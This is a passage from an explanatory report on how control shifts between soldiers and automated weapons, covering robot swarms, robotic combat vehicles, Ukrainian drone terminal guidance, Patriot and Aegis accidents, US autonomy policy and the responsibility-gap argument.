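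Recognising targets was also much easier than in war, where an enemy can hide and a frightened civilian may look like a threat. In the exercise, printed tags, similar to the square codes on parcels, stood for civilians, enemies and bombs. A robot's camera read each tag, and the software looked up what it meant. The exercise tested how the robots coped with wind, walls and bad radio links, but it hardly tested whether they could recognise unfamiliar people or objects. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with more recognition errors might give its commander more work.

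The figure of 100 robots also needs qualifying. After the visitors left on 16 November, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, but only 91 real ones were available, so at least 12 were simulated. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023), by the other team at Fort Campbell, reports that one user controlled 174 platforms, of which 84 were aircraft and 90 were ground vehicles. This shows that software can carry one person's orders to 174 machines, but it doesn't show how well the person keeps up with them.

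The robots in the first swarm all needed a connection to a base station. Those in the second system pass messages to one another, which might have prevented some of the overload. A more reliable network might help an overloaded commander more than a better workload sensor would.

On the last shift, the two commanders of the first swarm split their half of the town between them. The first commander's estimated workload never reached overload, and this commander said that sharing had lowered it. The second commander felt busier, but the researchers didn't measure that commander's workload that day. There was more talk in the room, and it was hard to tell whose order had caused something near the boundary. Passing robots to a second soldier can therefore relieve one soldier while adding to the other's work.

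### Soldiers and robotic combat vehicles

In 2020, US Army soldiers at Fort Carson in Colorado spent five weeks testing experimental armed Robotic Combat Vehicles, which were old M113 troop carriers fitted with remote controls. Breaking Defense's *Robots & Puddles* (2020) reports that each robot needed two operators, one to drive and one to handle the gun and sensors. The operators worked from modified Bradley fighting vehicles up to 2 kilometres behind.

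The soldiers could hand over some of the driving. An operator marked points on a map, and the robot drove between them, steering around rocks, stumps and fallen logs. But it couldn't judge holes. Its sensors couldn't distinguish a puddle 5 centimetres deep from one deep enough to submerge the vehicle, so a person had to look through the cameras and decide.

The target recognition software worked well while the robot stood still, but when the robot moved, its sights shook too much for the software to get a clear picture. Soldiers always made the decision to fire.

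These limits return work to soldiers when they are already busy. A robot crossing broken ground towards an enemy needs help with both driving and spotting targets. Major Corey Wallace, who was involved in the trial, said the operators were already fighting the vehicles, sending reports and arranging casualty evacuation. The robot handed work back when it had difficulty, whether or not the operator had time for it.

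In response, the Army considered adding an experienced sergeant to oversee two robot crews and deal with the rest of the unit, bringing the total to five people for two robots. At the time, the general in charge of modernising armoured vehicles wanted one person to control 12 robots by 2035.

Testing in 2024 moved further from that goal. The Army had expected one control vehicle with five soldiers to handle two robots, according to Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required to maneuver Army’s early Robotic* (2024). That July, a cavalry platoon tried to run four robots from two control vehicles and found it needed a third. If each vehicle carried five soldiers, the ratio rose from 2.5 soldiers per robot to 3.75. The second figure is an estimate because the Army didn't publish how many soldiers were in each vehicle.

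A platoon's need for a third vehicle is better evidence of overload than questionnaire answers, because the unit had to reorganise to do its mission. But the extra vehicle may have helped in several ways, such as by giving soldiers more screens or better radio positions. The published account doesn't identify which task the two original crews couldn't keep up with.

One person could direct about 100 OFFSET robots in 2021, while a platoon needed perhaps 15 people for four robotic combat vehicles in 2024. The standard of acceptable performance was very different. If a $750 OFFSET drone crashed, the mission continued. A robotic combat vehicle weighs several tonnes, may carry a gun and is expensive to lose, so soldiers steered it remotely much of the time. The OFFSET count also leaves out the people who prepared the robots and changed their batteries.

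At Fort Carson, a sergeant pointed out that the robots had no microphones, so operators couldn't hear a straining engine or branches breaking nearby. Wallace suggested adding a microphone, along with an artificial horizon to show operators when a vehicle was about to tip over. Both would help an operator who has to take back control of a vehicle she can't feel moving.

Soldiers also said they needed only about 30 minutes to learn to operate the robots. That is believable for the controls, but it doesn't show that they could tell when the software was about to fail. *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* (Aliotta, 2022) describes a later trial at Fort Hood that collected data and soldiers' feedback to help leaders decide what to buy. Such feedback is well suited to identifying missing equipment, such as a microphone, but much less suited to deciding when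 control should shift.

### Where the programme stands

The Army cancelled the Robotic Combat Vehicle competition in the spring of 2025. That July, *Senate authorizers still want the Army to buy six RCVs next year* (Minadeo, 2025) reported that some senators wanted the Army to buy six of the vehicles for $19 million to save the progress made on autonomy. In August, the Army asked companies about a replacement based on commercial vehicles, the Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle. It wanted prototypes for a "limited operational assessment" (Defense Daily, *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort*).

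The Army also began buying the driving software separately. That same month, it gave three companies a total of about $15.5 million to fit their software to light infantry trucks, with prototypes due to reach soldiers in May 2026. *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025) lists the companies as Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI. In November 2026, Shephard's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options* counted the original vehicle among several cancelled or failed American robot programmes, while other ground-robot projects continued.

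The 2024 crew ratio therefore applies to a vehicle the Army has dropped and to software that did little of the driving. Newer software may reduce the number of people needed, but measuring the reduction would require a trial in which the soldiers also have to fight, report and look after casualties.

### What units said in 2025 and 2026

Small drones raise the same problem at lower levels of command. Colonel Dave Lamborn commands a brigade of the 25th Infantry Division, which has tested many of them in Hawaii and the Philippines. In October 2025, he said that squads and teams shouldn't operate their own drones, and that the platoon, with roughly three dozen soldiers, was the lowest level that should. According to Seck, Lamborn thought squads already had enough to do controlling their fire teams, maintaining their weapons and shooting well.

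Lamborn's solution gives the drone to people with more attention to spare, without changing how work is divided between soldier and software. Someone else would watch the drone's video while the sergeant kept the vehicles and the radio. She would still need to hear about the disturbed earth, so the platoon would have to get a short message to her at the right moment.

His statement is good evidence of what an experienced commander wants after testing, but it doesn't separate workload from other factors. Moving drones up to the platoon also reduced the number of batteries and charging stations, which had been a serious problem in the jungle. Brigadier General Travis McIntosh of the 101st Airborne Division, whose brigades each have 300 to 400 drones for up to 5,000 soldiers, described a similar choice between carrying a drone and carrying a mortar. Better automation could free a pilot's attention,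 but soldiers would still have to carry the batteries.

Some officers would go further and create specialists. Naudet, Baird and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Infantry Doctrine Proposal* that infantry units have drone sections modelled on their mortar sections. A dedicated operator has fewer other duties to drop when a drone needs help, which should make it safer for the drone to hand back control.

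In the Project Sandhills 2.0 trials at Fort Bragg in August 2026, soldiers and companies used autonomous trucks, robots carrying breaching equipment, drone swarms, mine detectors and anti-drone defences together on the problem of getting through an obstacle defended by an enemy. Oliverio reports that an anti-drone turret fired only with human authorisation.

Breaching is a hard test for that arrangement because drones may attack while engineers are clearing mines and trucks are waiting to move, and each request to fire needs an answer within seconds. There was a human in the loop at Fort Bragg, but that doesn't show that this person would have time to judge each target in a real attack. To find out, testers would have to record how long soldiers took to answer each request, how many requests they missed and how often they approved a wrong one.

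More evidence may come soon. In July 2026, the Army chose four companies to build breaching robots that can work under fire and out of the operator's sight, and it plans to assess a unit equipped with them in early 2027. In October, it announced a new command for autonomous systems, which is supposed to get several types of these systems into service by fiscal 2028.

### Why drones haven't reduced the need for people

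On 19 November 2026, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published *Integrating Tactical UAVs into the Infantry Battalion* by Jack Watling and Robert Tollast. They conclude that drones help a battalion see, strike and survive but don't reduce the number of people it needs. Drones require operators, maintainers, supplies and protection, and units lose them at a high rate.

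The study draws on interviews with Ukrainian commanders and data from the war, and considers how a British light infantry battalion of 561 people could use drones. In Forces News' *Drones are unlikely to reduce the need for military personnel*, Tollast said that even a famous drone pilot depends on a team that includes specialists in radio frequencies and antennas, people who know how to hide the position and people who dig it.

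Fan-out counts only the operator, so it can rise even as the unit gets larger. In a hypothetical example, a unit of one pilot and four supporters runs one drone at a time, and better software then lets the pilot run three. If each extra drone needs one more person to prepare and supply it, the unit grows from five people to seven, although it needs fewer people per drone.

The finding is consistent with the OFFSET result, since that swarm also had a crew supporting it, but it counts against plans that treat a handover of control as a way to need fewer soldiers. Watling and Tollast also want drone operators to keep their core combat skills, which means that operators will sometimes have to fight and won't be able to supervise anything while they do.

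Interviews with commanders in a long war are stronger evidence than impressions from a two-week exercise, because those commanders have seen what happens when a drone team is too small. However, most of their drones need a pilot, so their experience can't establish how many people a much more autonomous force would need.

### When jamming cuts the link

In Ukraine, the most important shift of control happens when a drone loses its radio link, and has little to do with the pilot's workload. Many attack drones there are small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. The link often fails just before the end of the flight, because a jammer protects the target or the drone drops behind trees or buildings. Without help from software, the drone then usually misses.

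Terminal guidance is meant to cover that last stretch. It works roughly like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and marks it on the screen while the video is still clear.
2. Software on the drone stores what the target looks like and follows it from one video frame to the next.
3. When the link fails, the software keeps steering towards the target until the drone hits it or loses sight of it.

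A pilot may also switch the guidance on early if they expect to lose the link. In either case, the trigger is lost or threatened contact, even if the pilot is rested and has nothing else to do. Nobody measures the pilot's heart rate. One advantage of this trigger is that a drone can detect a lost signal within a fraction of a second. The rule also works the same way for every pilot.

The best available success rates come from the study of Ukrainian autonomy cited earlier, by the Washington think tank CSIS. It put the success rate of attacks at 10 to 20 percent for manually controlled drones and around 70 to 80 percent for drones with autonomous navigation. At the midpoints of these ranges, a unit would need about seven drones for each successful attack without autonomous navigation and fewer than two with it.

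These are estimates. CSIS presumably relied on Ukrainian units and developers, and developers have an interest in good results. If the two kinds of drone faced different targets or jamming, part of the difference may come from one kind having easier attacks.

Matviyuk, cited earlier, gave a less favorable estimate, that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets. The two claims may describe different steps, locking on to a target and then hitting it. If the software locks on to 45 percent of targets and hits 75 percent of those, it hits 34 percent overall. That would still be about twice the rate for manual control, but less than half of the headline figure.

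In RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* (26 November 2026), Noah Sylvia reports that Ukrainian systems frequently use machine vision to identify and track objects but rarely do much more in combat. With terminal guidance, a person has usually chosen the target, and the software takes over only the steering. This hands over the action stage of the four-stage model but leaves the decision stage with the soldier.

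According to Sylvia, the Sky Sentinel gun turret can in theory find and shoot down Russian drones by itself, but its crews rarely if ever let it. Ukrainian technicians and users told him that the automatic mode was immature and largely ineffective, because they lacked good data to train it and Russia keeps changing its drones. Operators with a working link therefore control the turrets remotely by hand, since the software performs badly against unfamiliar targets. Drone pilots who have lost their link accept the software's limits because they would usually miss without it.

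Handing control to the software when contact is lost has a serious drawback, because the pilot cannot take control back. A drone flying at 25 metres per second that loses its link 500 metres from a truck will arrive 20 seconds later. In that time, a person walking at normal speed could cover 28 metres and reach the truck, and the pilot could neither see this nor call off the attack. An enemy with a jammer can also choose when the handover happens and place a decoy where the software is likely to switch to it.

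A lost link could also trigger a response in the sergeant's ground vehicles, but a safer one. When jamming breaks the link, a vehicle can carry out the fallback she chose before the mission and wait for the signal to return. A drone already diving at a target has only seconds, so she would have to decide before the dive whether it should continue or turn away if she loses contact.

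## Accidents with automated air defence

Air defence crews hand over control when too many fast targets arrive at once, whereas drone pilots in Ukraine do so when they lose their radio link. Air defence is probably the oldest case of control shifting under load. In the early 1970s, the United States briefly deployed Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Its computer would run most of a battle once people had given permission to start.

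Suppose ten missiles will land in one minute, and an operator needs 15 seconds to check and approve each shot. She can approve four, and the other six get through. If the machine fires unless she objects, it can shoot at all ten, but she still has time to check only four.

### The modes of Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, entered service in January 1984. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but fires unless an operator stops it in automatic mode. The two modes roughly match levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale of automation. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

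In both automatic and semi-automatic modes, the radar finds an object and software classifies it. People are supposed to add information from other sources, such as where friendly aircraft are flying. The modes differ in who decides to fire, so a crew in semi-automatic mode may still approve a shot at something the software has wrongly labelled a missile.

Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle" because it can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. At first the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles too quickly for a person to take part in each step. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly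 all-or-nothing and gives operators few points at which to influence the system.

Public descriptions of the Navy's Aegis system are less detailed. Like Patriot, Aegis can let an operator decide whether to fire, or it can fire by itself. When it fires by itself, it follows rules that the ship's commander has set.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, the software of a US Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery fired, killing both airmen.

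The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the object an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

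The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the airmen no warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew contacted headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace.

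The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also too broad. They covered many such missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met the criteria. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the target had been a missile.

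Public sources don't establish which mode the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests someone approved the shot. Hawley writes that a change made after this accident let Patriot "remain" in automatic mode, which suggests it was already in that mode. The ministry calls the battery "autonomous", but only in the sense that it was operating apart from its headquarters.

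The mode may not have mattered much here. The crew saw a missile symbol and no friendly reply, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. Most crews would probably have approved the shot. US Central Command found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it couldn't fire until someone readied a launcher.

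On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who was coordinating several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. His order therefore removed the last thing preventing a shot, and the first available launcher fired.

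A PAC-3, Patriot's newer interceptor, hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and instantly killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, although The Register (2004) attributes the loss to two Patriot missiles. The crews could see a missile track, but there was no ballistic missile. The PAC-3 switches on its own seeker as it nears its target, and the seeker found White's aircraft. Hawley doubts that the crews knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. Public accounts don't give the time they had to decide, but Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to ask the Air Force for permission to fire.

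The director's order was a mode error. In semi-automatic mode, readying a launcher and firing it would have been separate steps, but in automatic mode the first led straight to the second. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what his order would do. The standby arrangement gave people back the decision to fire, but they had to remember that readying a launcher in automatic mode would also fire it.

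An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he hadn't stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. The board knew the track was false, while the director had seconds or minutes to doubt a system he had learned to trust.

### Could the crews have done the job?

Hawley argues that the Army turned its crews into monitors of a nearly autonomous system without preparing them for the work. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described that work in 2004 as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". By then the Army had also reduced crews' training and experience, although Hawley had warned about this reliance on automation in an unpublished 1992 paper.

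Hawley's account is partly about how he was proved right, but other investigators reached similar conclusions about training. The RAF board considered the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, yet found that their training had neglected false alarms. The US Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software.

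The argument about time is weaker, at least for the Tornado. The crew noticed the track at once and had a minute, several times longer than drivers typically need to understand a road scene, but they lacked information. Another ten minutes at their own screen would not have shown them that the Tornado's IFF was broken, though by then its flight path would probably have shown that it was not a threat. Better communications might have saved the Tornado even with the same crew, and practice with false alarms might have made them suspicious enough to wait.

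The F/A-18 case fits his argument better, because a director who had practised with the standby arrangement might have remembered what "ready" would do. But a clear warning on the director's display might have worked as well as more training, and would have been more dependable under stress.

Hawley goes further, arguing that people are so poor at monitoring that it is often unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He is no longer sure what training would be adequate. If he is right, more training can't fully solve the problem, and commanders' decisions about when to use automatic mode matter more. He still supports using it against a saturation attack, in which an enemy fires more missiles than people can handle.

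The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft in 30 days of the invasion of Iraq. Suppose air defence software misclassifies one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile and detects every real missile. Over those 30 days, it would give about four false warnings and nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be about friendly aircraft. In an attack by 100 missiles with 100 friendly flights in the air, the same software would most likely give no false warnings.

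Automatic mode was therefore poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft, even if it worked as designed. The decision to switch to it should depend on how many friendly aircraft are nearby and whether their IFF is working, not just on the number of incoming missiles.

After the second accident, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley says it effectively removed Patriot from combat, because permission would often come too late. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but also predicted that Patriot would have to fight missiles and aircraft at the same time in future wars. Operators would have the least time to use their added control in those conditions.

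### A human decision on USS Vincennes

Keeping the decision with a person doesn't prevent this kind of accident. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport. About seven minutes later, the ship's crew shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

Aegis tracked the airliner correctly. The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian IFF code. But crew members reported a descending Iranian F-14 fighter, and the captain, who had received no answer to radio warnings, authorised the launch. The Navy's investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read the data.

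In the Tornado case, the crew trusted a wrong classification from the software, whereas people on Vincennes misread correct data from the system. A rule that always gave doubtful decisions to the human would therefore not have saved the airliner.

An automatic mode would not necessarily have saved the people on the airliner, because the result would have depended on the rule the captain had set before the fight. A rule to fire on any unidentified aircraft approaching within a certain range might also have shot the airliner down, while one that checked whether the aircraft was climbing might have spared it.

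Human and machine error are also harder to separate than they seem. The operators' consoles gave altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings during a gun battle to find out. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses Vincennes and the Patriot accidents as evidence that flaws in how militaries acquire and develop software contribute to accidents. On that view, asking who made the final decision misses much of the cause. For the sergeant, an arrow showing that a person is moving towards her vehicle might prevent more mistakes than another chance to approve the vehicle's route.

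### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile hit one jet just after both crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other.

The carrier's aircraft had attacked the Houthis in Yemen that evening, who had responded with drones and missiles sooner than the Americans expected. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile.

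The crew had poor information about the aircraft around them. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's investigation, reports that Link 16, the network that connects ships and aircraft, had gone down for about three hours earlier that night. The ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) was also failing, but the people on watch didn't know. They had tagged the two jets as "unknown", and observers on the ship believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing.

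The investigators concluded that the captain "had low situational awareness" and that his team couldn't help him regain it. They judged his decision wrong given all the information available to him, and the Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. Hawley's warning about hindsight also applies here, because investigators can put together information that was scattered among several tired people at the time. But this captain had more information than the crew that shot down the Tornado, and some of the faults had been recurring for weeks.

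Public accounts of the investigation attribute the decision to the captain but don't give the Aegis setting or how long he had to decide. They do report that after a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", the battle watch captain, an officer overseeing the fight, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had finished their flights long before then. Designers of an automatic mode that relies on someone objecting within seconds should not assume that anyone will object in time.

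Official explanations also differ in emphasis. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion across the group. The criticism is reasonable, because Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. But the command's short summary doesn't mention the equipment. Navy officers told reporters, including TWZ's, that the IFF software problem went beyond cruisers and that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the accident. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

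Gettysburg is the closest of these cases to the sergeant's ambush, because people were under strain while their machines were giving them bad information. But the ship's equipment had been failing before the attack. A known IFF fault could trigger a requirement for a second source of identification before any shot, provided the people on watch know about the fault. This won't always work, since in the Tornado case neither crew knew about the failure. The RAF's reviewing commander therefore wanted a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check with a control authority after each take-off.

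### The losses of 2026

More recent cases add little evidence so far about automatic modes. On 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, friendly fire destroyed three US F-15Es over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. US Central Command attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who believed that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. If so, a pilot probably made the decision to fire. In late September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that public information still didn't fully explain the misidentification.

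On 4 December, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports that this finding is preliminary and a full investigation is under way. The incident followed Iranian drone and missile attacks, so the conditions resembled those in the Gettysburg case. Central Command has not explained what part, if any, automation played.

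### Why accidents don't give error rates

An accident report can establish the order of events and how they led to the accident. The F/A-18 case shows how an order to prepare became an order to fire, and one such case is enough to show that the design permits it. But the record may have gaps. The Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to identify the exact causes of the Patriot accidents, and the Navy redacted much of its Gettysburg report.

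Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition flights, or one per 20,500 flights. It made 11 known engagements, nine against missiles and two against these aircraft, so 18 percent were against friendly aircraft. The first rate matters to a pilot deciding whether it is safe to fly, and the second to a commander deciding whether to trust a launch. Neither rate allows a comparison between automatic and semi-automatic mode, because the public reports don't give the number of engagements in each.

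The accident reports also leave out the mistakes that people caught. Suppose Patriot crews stopped 20 wrong engagements in 2003 and missed two. They would have caught 91 percent of the system's errors. The two reports could read the same if the crews had stopped none.

Investigators also cannot rerun the war with a different division of control. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none caused damage. Crews using semi-automatic mode might have avoided shooting down the F/A-18 but let a missile through. The Air Force's restriction could have provided a comparison, but Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage.

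Near misses would help fill the gap if crews recorded them. Gettysburg targeted a third F/A-18 but didn't fire, and the public learned of it only because the two shots it did fire led to an investigation. Tests are more useful because testers know what each object on the screen really is and can count both the errors and the times someone caught them. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they hadn't trained for.

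## Who is responsible when control shifts

After USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets, the Navy relieved the captain of command, although failing equipment had misled his crew. An Army board wanted to reprimand the Patriot director for an engagement the software had started. Assigning responsibility is even harder when control has passed from a person to a machine moments before the shot. Governments have rules about human control of weapons, and philosophers have long argued over who is responsible when that control fails. But most of this work treats a weapon as either autonomous or not, and barely covers control that shifts during a mission.

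### What the US directive requires

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for modest changes. Unless the Pentagon has issued the update since then, which is unclear, the version in force is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

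The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A system that does this under an operator who can override it is still autonomous, but is called "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find and track potential targets, suggest which to attack first and guide the missile as it nears the target.

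Suppose one of the sergeant's ground vehicles carries a machine gun. If the gun fires only if she approves, it is semi-autonomous. If it fires after ten seconds unless she objects, it is autonomous, even though the two versions might look identical on her screen. A Ukrainian drone that steers itself to a truck after losing its link is semi-autonomous, because the pilot chose the truck.

The directive mainly requires that a weapon's design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic both criticise it for not defining "appropriate". There is a case for leaving the word open, since defending a ship from missiles and patrolling a village require different kinds of judgment. But without a definition, it is hard to prove that an overloaded soldier had too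 little room for judgment.

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before units receive them. The directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases, or crewed vehicles and ships, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These weapons may select only materiel targets, meaning equipment such as missiles and drones. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that defend robots, even when the attack isn't time-critical.

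These exemptions remove only the extra approval. The weapons still need testing and a legal review, and the requirement for human judgment still applies. In effect, the Pentagon permits machine control with less scrutiny from senior officials when an attack comes too fast for people to handle. That is reasonable for missile defense, where there is no time for discussion and the target is unlikely to be a civilian. Supervision is the weak point, because the operator must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, and the Patriot cases suggest she is least likely to manage that during a saturation attack.

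The senior review was also little used, at least in its early years. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need.

Three provisions concern control that changes during a mission. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the same approval as a fully autonomous one, unless an exemption covers it. Testers must examine each new operating state, and may have to retest the whole system if engineers change how it moves between states. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

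In effect, that last provision hands control back to the operator. Read literally, it also covers an operator who is too busy to answer, because the weapon may not continue without her input. But the directive has no rule on whether a soldier's workload may trigger a change of mode. It regulates which modes a weapon may have and leaves designers and commanders to decide when to switch. It also does not apply to unarmed vehicles, so it does not cover most of the handovers in the sergeant's convoy.

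Congress may tighten the American rules. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

### The UN talks, the Red Cross and other governments

International talks have not produced a binding rule. The 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. According to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), an overwhelming majority wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. But the convention works by consensus, so one country could block the mandate.

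Delegates to a UN arms conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons that may carry no legal obligations. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that talks will continue until 2028 and blames Russia for the failure to agree on a treaty mandate. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames American opposition as well.

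The International Committee of the Red Cross took a stricter position in May 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the targets, area, duration and scale of use, and supervision that lets a person intervene in time. Under the first ban, the sergeant's vehicle could never take over the decision to shoot someone, however busy she was. The second ban is harder to apply to a machine whose reliability changes with its surroundings. A gun that is predictable on a clear road might become unpredictable two minutes later in smoke.

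Britain's policy is closer to the American one. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, quotes British rules from November 2024 that call for "appropriate human oversight". It also quotes wider British doctrine, which provides for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Under that wording, an officer could argue that a saturation attack justifies very little human involvement, or that it calls for more.

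China's 2022 working paper for the UN talks covers a much narrower set of weapons. It describes unacceptable weapons as having several features together, including that no human takes part at any point in carrying out the task and that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A weapon that shifts control back and forth between a soldier and the machine would not fit that description, because a person takes part some of the time.

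None of these policies sets out when control over the use of force may shift because a soldier is overloaded, or when it must shift back, so a commander who wants such a rule has to write it.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

Without a clear rule, a handover might leave nobody answerable for a death. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she was aware of what was happening and had control over it.
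2. An overloaded soldier lacks awareness.
3. An automatic handover removes her control.
4. A machine can't be responsible for anything.
5. So, if she was the only person supervising the machine, nobody at the scene is responsible.

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where no one can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. The best-known argument that weapons could create one is Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines a weapon that makes its own choices, which neither its programmers nor its commander can predict, and asks who should answer for it if it commits a war crime. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the army of the risk, or to blame the commander, who did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only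 if someone is answerable for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong.

The first premise is too strong. A drunk driver may be unaware of the child in the road and unable to brake in time, but we still blame him because he chose to drink. If the sergeant muted her alerts to hear the radio better, or took on a sixth robot when her orders allowed three, she likewise shares responsibility for what she then missed. If her company commander gave her the six robots, he is more responsible than she is for her lack of awareness.

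Armed forces don't treat being unaware as a complete excuse. The Gettysburg investigators faulted the captain's decision despite his low situational awareness, because he had enough information to know better. A captain's job includes staying informed. It is less clear whether this reasoning applies to a sergeant whose equipment sent her more information than anyone could follow.

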